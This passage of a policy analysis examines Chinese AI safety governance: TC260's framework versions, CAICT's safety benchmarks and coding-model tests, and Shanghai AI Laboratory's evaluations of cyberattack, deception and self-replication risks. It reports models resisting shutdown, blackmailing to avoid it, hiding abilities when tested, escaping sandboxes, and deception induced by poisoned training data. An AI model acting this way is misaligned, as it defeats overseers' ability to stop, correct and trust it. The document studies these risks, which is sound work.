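### What version 2.0 added

Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a remote possibility. It said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV. Version 2.0 described how this might begin, with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

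Version 2.0 recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" so that an operator can stop the system quickly. These controls work only if the system does not interfere with them, a problem the drafters took up a year later.

Version 2.0 of the framework warned that extremists could acquire dangerous knowledge about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It recommended excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This would make a model less knowledgeable, but it would not stop the model from retrieving the same material from an outside source. A developer would also need to control what the model can look up and test how it answers.

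The passages on open-weight models have a similar weakness. Sheehan and Singer call them the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. Version 2.0 warns that a flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train harmful versions. Yet the only countermeasure it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does not address criminals who retrain a model without flaws to cause harm.

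### How the five grades work

Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. In 2.0 TC260 introduced a way to grade their risks using three factors:

- The application scenario, roughly what the system does and what depends on it.
- The level of intelligence, which concerns how capable the system is.
- The application scale, or how widely people use it.

The result is one of five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious risk. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, and OhmyNews reports that it also keeps the five grades.

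Suppose a city's power company builds an agent on an open-weight model and lets it reroute electricity when a line fails. The application scenario points to a high grade because a mistake could cut off hospitals. The level of intelligence does too, because the agent makes and carries out its own plan before an engineer can review it. The scale is harder to judge, since only a few dozen engineers use the agent but a million residents depend on it. The fourth grade, "major", seems reasonable.

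If power companies nationwide adopted the same agent, one fault could black out many cities, and "extremely serious" would be the better grade. If the company used the model only to answer billing questions, "low" or "moderate" would probably be enough. The model is identical in all three cases, so the grade depends mostly on how it is used.

Another assessor could reasonably give the agent a different grade. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and it is meant for each sector's regulator to adapt. An energy regulator, for example, would have to decide whether scale means the number of users or the number of people affected.

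The grading also fits unreleased frontier models poorly. Such a model has no public application and no users outside the laboratory, so level of intelligence is the only criterion that clearly applies. An assessor might give it a low grade even if it can already find serious flaws in other companies' software. Sector regulators are unlikely to see the model at this stage, because they supervise its eventual uses.

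### What changed in version 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the update to AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether progress will outrun human prediction and control.

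Agents now have their own heading among the application risks, with four types of problem:

- Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- The agent misunderstands its goal, or an attacker changes the goal.
- An attacker tampers with the tools the agent uses or the answers they return.
- False or stolen information in the agent's memory leads to bad decisions or leaks.

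Embodied AI, such as robots and driverless vehicles, has a separate heading too. Wen told CCTV that this is a structural change because an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. The framework says that one machine's failure in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles could spread to the others.

The most important change for frontier AI is in the section on inherent risks, which lists models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A separate box describes reported cases. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

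The framework attributes the cases to "industry reports" and does not name the models. The escapes resemble a July 2026 incident, mentioned in NDTV's article, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The wording suggests that TC260 learned of such behaviour from public reports, many of which come from foreign developers and testers. These passages give no sign that Chinese companies had reported similar cases to the CAC.

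The framework acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. If a model can tell that it is being tested and hide an ability, a good result may only show that the model recognised the test. This is a serious problem for any Chinese regulatory process that relies on assessments before launch, including filing.

Version 3.0 also covers cyberattacks in more detail than the filing standard does. It warns that attackers with little skill can now launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language, and that defences based on known patterns may fail against attacks that keep changing. It adds a case in which no one intends an attack, but an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself that breaking into another system is the best way to finish it. The police could then have to investigate an attack that no person chose to carry out.

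TC260 criticises the safeguards of both closed and open models. A closed model's developer sets the rules alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy. The criticism of closed models supports the Chinese industry's argument for open ones, but in criticising open models TC260 also concedes the main objection to releasing a dangerous model's weights.

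The new appendix on agents fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text. According to OhmyNews's commentary, the appendix's main measures are to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, to have a person approve high-risk operations, and to withdraw a retired agent's credentials and shut down any processes it still has running. These measures could help with monitoring, since an investigator could trace an action to a particular agent and its owner.

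According to the same commentary, another new element is a more detailed plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try out new products under supervision, with some protection from penalties. The commentary mentions entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which companies are exempt from liability. Sandboxes could let regulators see products early, but only those that companies choose to enter.

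The list also remains political, grouping models that deceive their testers with the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews reports that cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security appear elsewhere in the document, and an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. These entries reflect the broad meaning of *anquan* and make it harder to tell which risks the authorities consider urgent.

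### From the Framework to standards and tests

TC260 turns parts of the Framework into technical standards, which tell companies in more detail what to do. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it released a draft plan called the *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*, which listed existing standards and those still to be written. AI Safety in China (2025) noted that the technical standards plans of that period included frontier risks. But the early standards that Sheehan and Singer mention were for labelling AI-generated content.

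Prohibited content is the clearest example of a Framework risk that companies can test for, because the filing standard sets pass marks for it. The first version of the standard came out seven months before the Framework. The Framework therefore contributed little to the best-developed test, which covers a risk that the CAC was already regulating.

In March 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, known as WG9. A group for emerging technologies had previously handled most of this work along with subjects such as quantum computing. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs:

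- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT.
- Wei Kai of CAICT.
- Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

The group thus includes institutes that answer to the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results.

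A few days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which were more practical. They cover the grading of AI applications, companies' ability to manage AI security, services that imitate people, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None of the six mentions deception, weapons or loss of control, although standards on agents and guardrails could include tests for them.

The work on grading is the most direct attempt to put the Framework into practice. Ten days after TC260 released version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. A standard could settle questions about cases like the power company's agent, such as how to measure scale. The standard was still on the list of priorities in April 2026, and TC260 had not yet updated its 2025 plan to match version 2.0. The Framework seems to change faster than the standards meant to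 implement it.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft 3.0, said that regular professional tests were urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. His remarks appear in *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), a CCTV report republished by China National Radio. The filing standard already requires providers to check for backdoors, so Wang may want more frequent or more independent tests.

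In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review some of them and make spot checks. This would give officials more information than company paperwork alone. But Li did not say how often regulators would check or whether they would see a model before its training was finished.

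China has begun drafting a stronger instrument, a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first in the world.

### Official concern or a list without enforcement?

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explanation of 2.0 that it had brought existential risks into policy, which he regarded as one of the most important changes. Much of the later evidence supports his view. Each version discusses loss of control more concretely than the one before, and 3.0 describes behaviour that has already occurred. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before 3.0 was released, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, so the drafters' concern also exists inside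 the regulator.

Sheehan and Singer argue that Chinese agencies and developers were the main audience for 2.0, which makes it better evidence of what officials think. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led to domestic standards. Their argument is weaker for 3.0. A foreign ministry spokesperson cited it one day after its release, when journalists asked about American researchers' warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xi was about to visit Washington, so the document was useful in diplomacy, whether or not its drafters intended that.

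Sceptics point to how little the Framework requires. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, and it is hard to tell which take priority. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the main concern behind China's binding AI rules. The drafters of version 3.0 call innovation and development the "first priority". AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has also ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

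Enforcement is weakest during training. Technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that version 3.0 calls for developers to check safety while they train a model. But it gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access. The inspection powers in the generative AI rules apply only to companies that serve the Chinese public. The Framework does not require developers to tell anyone if they discover that an unreleased model deceives its testers.

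In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. This explanation fits both sets of evidence, since officials who think this way would want better tests and emergency measures but resist rules that slow Chinese developers. In May 2026, before the release of 3.0, Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what to think of it.

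The Framework is good evidence that specialists around the CAC worry about extreme risks, but much weaker evidence that the leadership would delay a Chinese model because of them. The mandatory standard on agents should be more informative, because it will have to specify which risks companies must test for. If it required a test of whether an agent obeys a shutdown order, it would turn one of the new warnings in version 3.0 into a duty. If it covers only permissions and record-keeping, companies could comply without checking for the behaviour that version 3.0 describes.

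## The safety tests of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

TC260's Framework warns of models that deceive their testers or escape human control, but it contains no tests for either. CAICT, MIIT's testing institute, has begun to add both risks to its programme. Its tests are voluntary, and it writes the questions itself, whereas under the filing system each company writes the questions for its own model.

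### Reports, benchmark results and certificates

CAICT's research reports describe the risks of AI and advise companies on how to manage them. The *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), for example, proposed a scheme that starts with a company's overall governance and then covers identifying, assessing and responding to risks. CAICT also wrote the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) with Alibaba Cloud and other organisations.

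The benchmark results come from the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that CAICT launched in April 2024 with the AIIA. They show how a group of models did on a particular risk, usually without naming the model behind each score.

CAICT also offers companies tests that lead to a certificate. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, the newsletter of George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026 and planned to publicise the results. The tests cover products including coding models, AI smartphones and model development platforms. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so the certificates will probably reveal little about the weakest products.

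### The reports of November 2025 and January 2026

CAICT published two easily confused reports on AI safety within about seven weeks. AI Safety in China describes the first, a 58-page report released on 24 November 2025. Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), a news item of 9 January 2026, announced the second, which has 2025 in its title.

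CAICT's *Research Report on AI Safety Governance (2025)*, the January document, is separate from the November report. It mostly advises companies on developing, deploying and using AI safely, and its 44 numbered pages contain neither the ranking of risks nor the results for 15 coding models that appeared in November. It also mentions a New York law signed in December 2025 and draft CAC rules that it dates to January 2026, so CAICT cannot have finished it in November.

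ChinAI calls the November report a 40-page PDF, which is closer to the length of the January report. But ChinAI lists the same 15 coding models with the same ratings as AI Safety in China, so both newsletters must be describing the November report. The difference between 40 and 58 pages may come from the layout or from a different edition.

Ding partly translated a slide version of the January report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slides and the January text cite the same figures from the news platform Jinri Toutiao, which blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024. ChinAI lists the four authors' affiliations as CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, so CAICT's findings reach at least two ministries through the people who write them.

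### How the benchmark changed

The first version of the benchmark covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics. The January report says more than 30 organisations helped launch it and it contains over a million test items. It uses more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads.

In April 2024, the topics also included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI. CAICT was therefore already interested in attitudes that might lead a model to escape control. Such questions have limited value because a model that denies wanting power may behave differently once it has software tools and a goal.

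The published results covered fewer topics in 2025. The first-quarter update, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, then corrected himself when he found the detailed tests of coding models. AI Safety in China counts both hallucination and coding, and still describes the 2025 results as narrower than the original plan. This seems right, since neither topic covers a model's attitude to power or to people.

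CAICT released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. It keeps content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications, and adds three areas:

- Frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- Scenario safety, for industries such as energy, finance and transport.
- Emerging applications, meaning agents and the platforms they run on.

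By April 2026, CAICT had published results for only one of these areas, on-device agents, which run on the user's own phone or computer. It had published none for frontier safety or the industry scenarios, and the tests it had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework. Ding's selection from the 2026 programme includes tests of security agents and of autonomy in AI coding, but none named as a test of deception or loss of control.

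Adding these risks to the framework gives CAICT's staff a mandate to work on them, but it does not yet give officials information about any particular model. In the January report, CAICT calls current methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, so the delay may be partly technical.

### The test of 15 coding models

The coding test is the clearest evidence CAICT has published on a frontier risk. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), and two from DeepSeek. The full results followed in the November report.

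The models had to write code from a description (text-to-code), rewrite existing code (code-to-code) and explain code in words (code-to-text). CAICT looked for mistakes, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software. The January report describes more than 15,000 coding tests, which CAICT built from real open-source projects in nine programming languages and combined with 13 attack methods. CAICT probably used these tests, or a later version of them, on the 15 models.

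CAICT gave one model its best rating, "controllable" risk. It rated three models low risk, nine medium and two high. The table shows the main rates that AI Safety in China reports. These rates refer to different things and cannot be added together.

| Test | Result | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code: working attack code | 32.7% | Attempts by non-experts |
| Text-to-code: code that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% | Outputs |
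| Advanced prompt attacks that the models rejected | Below 40% | Attacks |
| Code-to-code: malicious rewriting that the models resisted | 53.7% | Malicious rewriting tasks |

The 9.5 percent could be a share of all outputs or only of the working attack code, though the wording fits the first reading better. 1,000 attempts would produce about 327 pieces of working attack code, of which 95 would be ready to use under the first reading and about 31 under the second. It is also unclear whether CAICT recruited people without expertise or wrote the kind of request that such people would make.

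The results are persuasive on the main point, that these models often helped with requests they should have refused and that their safeguards failed more often when the request was disguised. A model could perform this badly and still pass the main tests for filing, which do not specifically cover cyberattacks.

The results are much weaker evidence of how far the models help an attacker. To measure that, CAICT would need to compare people who used a model with similar people who had only a search engine, and the published results include no such comparison. Working code also has to get past the target's defences. CAICT's percentages do not measure whether coding models could enable autonomous, wide-scale cyberattacks, as it warns, though the warning may well be right.

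The test also covered only open-source models, so it provides no evidence about closed Chinese models or American ones. By late 2026 it was more than a year old. Still, testing open-source models made sense because CAICT did not need a company's permission, and weak safeguards are hardest to repair in these models.

### False answers and obedient agents

All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination test gave false or unsupported answers more than 10 percent of the time, according to ChinAI, and some did far worse than others. These may not be the same 15 models as in the coding test. The January report gives a similar figure for language models and a rate above 30 percent for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. These rates come from CAICT's tests and may differ from those in everyday use.

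*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University, argues that a language model's safety is closely linked to the accuracy of its knowledge, though Western safety researchers might consider accuracy a matter of quality rather than safety. Accuracy also matters to CAICT's ministry, which promotes the use of AI in industry and needs to know whether a hospital or a bank can rely on it.

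CAICT also found new problems in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a joint test with Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk", and checking only the final answer would not detect it.

Another domestic reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced 200 percent more harmful content when testers tried to lead it astray. The rate tripled, but a rise from 1 to 3 percent would be far less worrying than one from 20 to 60 percent.

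AI Safety in China reports that the on-device agents rarely produced harmful content but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might decline to write a threatening message but still follow an instruction to send a user's private files to a stranger. The filing standard mostly checks what a model writes, so it would detect harmful content much more easily than a failure to refuse an unsafe task. CAICT's results are an early sign that officials will need different tests as companies move from chatbots to agents.

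### How CAICT ranks risks

In the November report, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely risks that current systems already pose come first, though CAICT gave no examples of these. Risks such as those from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage come last.

CAICT's own ratings for two risks show how the method works.

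| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in certain industries leak data | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Advanced AI becomes self-aware or escapes human control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

Loss of control therefore ranks below a data leak even though the harm could be far greater. CAICT published no formula, but a simple scoring exercise shows that the third criterion, maturity, produces this ranking. Suppose that "low" counts as 1 and "high" as 3. The data leak scores 1 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 3 for maturity, a total of 7. Loss of control scores 3, 1 and 1, a total of 5. Without maturity, the two risks tie at 4, and loss of control would rank higher if "very high" severity counted as 4.

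A good argument for including maturity is that a ministry can order companies to fix data leaks today but has few proven measures against a system that does not exist yet. However, a technology's immaturity is also one of the main reasons to think a harm unlikely, so CAICT may be counting the same fact twice.

The likelihood rating is also doubtful, partly because it depends on what counts as loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It suggests the term can mean either that a system stops following rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. In November 2025, some systems already ignored their instructions at times, but it seemed unlikely that one would permanently escape human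 management in the near term.

CAICT's January report cites such cases. In experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 tests. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 percent of runs. These were staged experiments, and the models could not have done lasting damage. They show that some of the necessary behaviour had already appeared, which is better evidence against the low maturity rating than against the low likelihood rating.

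Experts are also divided on how likely loss of control is, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In a survey described in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. These are opinions about many kinds of risk, but if a 10 percent chance counts as "low", a ranking that gives severity no extra weight will underrate the worst outcomes.

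The method is even harder to apply to weapons. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of the issue. In January CAICT wrote that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biochemical weapons is hard to calculate. One of the method's three ratings is therefore missing for one of the most severe risks.

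CAICT's ranking was defensible in 2025 as a guide to what companies should fix first, but it is less convincing as a guide to what the state should watch. CAICT says that loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The later break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is also a good reason to rate loss of control as more likely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, already includes tests for deception, so the lack of a mature technology need not prevent monitoring.

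### What CAICT learns from abroad

CAICT relies heavily on foreign research for its knowledge of misbehaving models. The January report cites Apollo Research, Redwood Research and OpenAI on how to detect a model that hides its abilities, and describes how METR, an American testing group, evaluates models before release. The slides cite German research on attacks that get around safeguards. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an AI safety document from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists Liu Bo of CAICT as a contributor.

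The quality of this material varies. The slides cite a game, covered by a YouTube chess channel, in which DeepSeek supposedly persuaded ChatGPT that the rules of chess had changed. The November report supports its concern about self-awareness with a case of AI agents that talked in a non-human language, although computers routinely exchange data that people can't read.

CAICT also misdescribes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Its summary lists persuasion as one of four main risk areas, but OpenAI removed that category after version 1. Two links in the footnotes carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so one of the writers apparently used the chatbot to find foreign sources.

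CAICT also uses foreign events to support its focus on practical problems. It notes that France renamed the 2025 AI "safety" summit an "action" summit and that Britain renamed its AI safety institute. It concludes that governments have shifted their attention from broad risks to those that hold back industry. But the foreign experiments it cites a few pages later suggest that the broad risks were becoming more concrete at the same time.

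In the November report, CAICT says that foreign benchmarks emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. Less than three months later, CAICT released version 2.0 of its own benchmark, which looks like an attempt to close this gap.

### Adviser, partner and tester

CAICT advises MIIT, helps to write standards and runs the AIIA's secretariat. It also drafted safety commitments that 22 companies had signed by the time of the January report, and it tests those companies' products. In the January report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and support. It shares the copyright of the 2024 report on model safety with Alibaba Cloud.

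These ties keep the programme going, because companies help build the tests and agree to take them. In a 2025 comparison of three Chinese safety evaluations, Ding called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". Staff who work with developers also learn about problems that companies do not publish.

But CAICT has reasons not to embarrass its partners. ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. Hiding the names in the coding test may be justified, because criminals could otherwise look up which open-source model writes attack code most readily. That is a weak reason to hide models' hallucination rates, which would help customers choose a safer product.

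CAICT did not say which model received which rating, so its results reveal little about each developer's models. It rated only four of the 15 coding models below medium risk, and nine of the 15 were Alibaba's, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models could have received any rating.

MIIT could presumably ask its own institute for the models' names, so it may know much more than the public does. Whether it does so is not public. Neither newsletter reports that a poor rating led a company to withdraw or repair a model. The CAC has no stated duty to consider CAICT's ratings when it reviews a filing, even though the ratings could give its reviewers information that the company's own test does not. Developers who have built products on one of the two high-risk models would benefit most if the models were named, because they could add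 their own safeguards.

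## Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities

By April 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory had reported twice on whether particular models could carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon, mislead their testers or copy themselves to another computer. CAICT had published no results on deception or loss of control by that date. The laboratory also publishes scores under the models' names, which CAICT mostly does not do.

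The Shanghai city government backs the laboratory, which makes its work state-affiliated, but the findings are those of its researchers. Twenty-one of them signed the second report, and no ministry did. The signatories include the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. A poor test result has no legal effect on a model.

### Warning lines and risk zones

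The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applies a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, the independent Beijing organisation. For each risk, the researchers describe three things:

- The deployment environment, meaning where the model runs and what it can reach, such as software tools or the internet.
- The threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm. This is often a malicious user, but it can be the model itself if it tends to undermine human control.
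- The enabling capability, meaning what the model would have to be able to do.

The combination of a model's abilities, where it runs and who uses it matters more than any one of these. A model that can find flaws in servers poses little threat on an isolated computer used only by its developer, but it could do serious damage in the hands of a criminal group with internet access.

The researchers then draw two lines, which divide models into three zones. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, such as an AI system able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. A yellow line is an early warning, marking a scenario that could lead to such an outcome.

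| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Has not crossed the yellow line | Release it normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Has crossed the yellow line but not the red one | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use it |
| Red | Has crossed the red line | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

The red zone covers development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a model that nobody outside the company has used. China's filing rules do not cover such models. But the laboratory can only test models it can download or buy access to, so only the developer can apply the zones to an unreleased model.

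### The cyberattack tests, step by step

For cyberattacks, the researchers considered environments ranging from criminals' anonymous servers to a state's covert operations. They used separate tests and yellow lines for models that help a human attacker and models that carry out the attack largely alone.

The test for the helper uses CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. To solve a task, the model has to get into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. Its safety score is the share of tasks it fails to solve. The laboratory put the yellow line at 0.6, which a model crosses by solving at least 17 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, 10, for a score of 0.75.

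PACEBench, the test for the lone attacker, is more realistic. In nine of its 15 scenarios, the model has to exploit one known software flaw. Three others contain several machines, one requires a chain of break-ins from one network to the next, and two include a firewall. A model gets five attempts at each scenario, and harder scenarios carry more weight. The yellow line for this test is a safety score of 0.5, which a model crosses if it earns more than 50 points out of 100.

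The table shows the ten highest scorers on the two tests taken together. A higher score means a more capable attacker.

| Model | Developer's country | CyBench tasks solved | PACEBench points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 22.5% | 41.7 |
| o4-mini | United States | 22.5% | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 22.5% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 20.0% | 26.7 |
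| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 25.0% | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 17.5% | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 17.5% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.0% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | France | 5.0% | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | China | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| *Yellow line* | | *Above 40%* | *Above 50* |

No model crossed either line, so the laboratory placed all of them in the green zone for cyberattacks.

The PACEBench line is sensible. The nine single-flaw scenarios are worth 30 points and the three with several machines are worth 20, so a model that solved all twelve would reach the line but not cross it. To cross it, a model would also have to get past a firewall or complete the chain of break-ins. No model completed the chain, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B got into the first machine. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, and none got past a well-configured one.

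The green result is limited evidence that the models are safe. The researchers proposed the thresholds after seeing the scores, so it is unsurprising that every model fell on the safe side. Each model also attempted each CyBench task only once, with a limit of 30 messages, and a determined attacker would try more often. The researchers write that they cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines, and they advise developers to add safeguards as a precaution. The report's abstract omits this caveat and says that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

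The red line for cyberattacks is even weaker. The laboratory concluded that no existing benchmark is comprehensive or realistic enough to test for it, and that a proper test would need simulated critical infrastructure and the judgement of security experts. No score on these two tests could have put a model in the red zone, so the finding that no model crossed the red line is very weak evidence that the models are below it.

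The green result is compatible with the medium risk rating that CAICT gave most of the coding models it tested. CAICT measured whether a model would write malicious code on request, while the laboratory measured whether it could complete a break-in. A model that readily writes malicious code may still be bad at break-ins.

### Results across the risk areas

The laboratory published a second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. This edition updated five of the seven risk areas and left out the other two, collusion and biological and chemical risks.

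| Risk area | What the tests look for | Zones in July 2025 | Main addition in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can break into computer systems | All models green | 17 more PACEBench scenarios, for a total of 32 |
| Biological and chemical risks | Dangerous knowledge, and whether a model refuses to share it | Most models possibly yellow | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Whether a model can change the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
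| Deception and scheming | Whether a model lies under pressure or hides abilities from testers | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A small share of bad training data made models dishonest in other areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model appears to follow its developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
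| Self-replication | Whether a model can set up a working copy of itself without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A scenario with scarce resources and the threat of being shut down |
| Collusion | Whether several AI agents can cooperate in fraud | No zone | Not updated |

The laboratory did not give collusion a zone because the risk depends on how many agents interact, which a test of one model's abilities cannot capture. Neither edition covers accidents, such as a model's misjudgement in a power station. The framework treats accidents as a separate category of risk, alongside misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* web page, where the laboratory's researchers publish their work on the subject.

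The biology results are the most worrying in the July edition. In one test, the models had to find a deliberate mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Human experts found 38.4 percent of the mistakes and OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1 percent. On separate multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models with 76.9 percent, just below the experts' 79.0 percent. The ability to correct a failed experiment is useful to any biologist, but it could also help someone who is trying and failing to grow a dangerous pathogen.

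These are still tests of knowledge. Like CAICT, the laboratory did not compare people who used a model with people who did not, and it describes its tests as a stand-in for such a study. It therefore said only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. The same caution would have suited the cyberattack result, where the researchers had similar doubts but rated every model green.

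The February edition puts more weight on remedies. The researchers developed a training method that reduced the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62 percent without making the model less capable. They also found that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make a model deceptive on unrelated subjects, a useful warning for developers who train on material from the internet or the output of other models. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe shortcuts.

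The researchers also followed agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers found that these interactions did not necessarily make the agents less safe.

The abstract and overview table of the February edition no longer give a zone for each area, so it is hard to tell whether models that were green in July had moved to yellow by February. That is the main thing an early warning system should show. In April 2026, AI45Lab's page still listed the February edition as current.

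### Which models the laboratory could reach

The two editions cover different sets of models.

| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for including a model | 10 July 2025 | 31 January 2026 |
| Models tested | 18 | 13 |
| Chinese models | 8, from Alibaba and DeepSeek | 8, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu |
| Foreign models | 10, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI | 5, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
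| Closed Chinese models | None | Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 |
| Closed American models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 |

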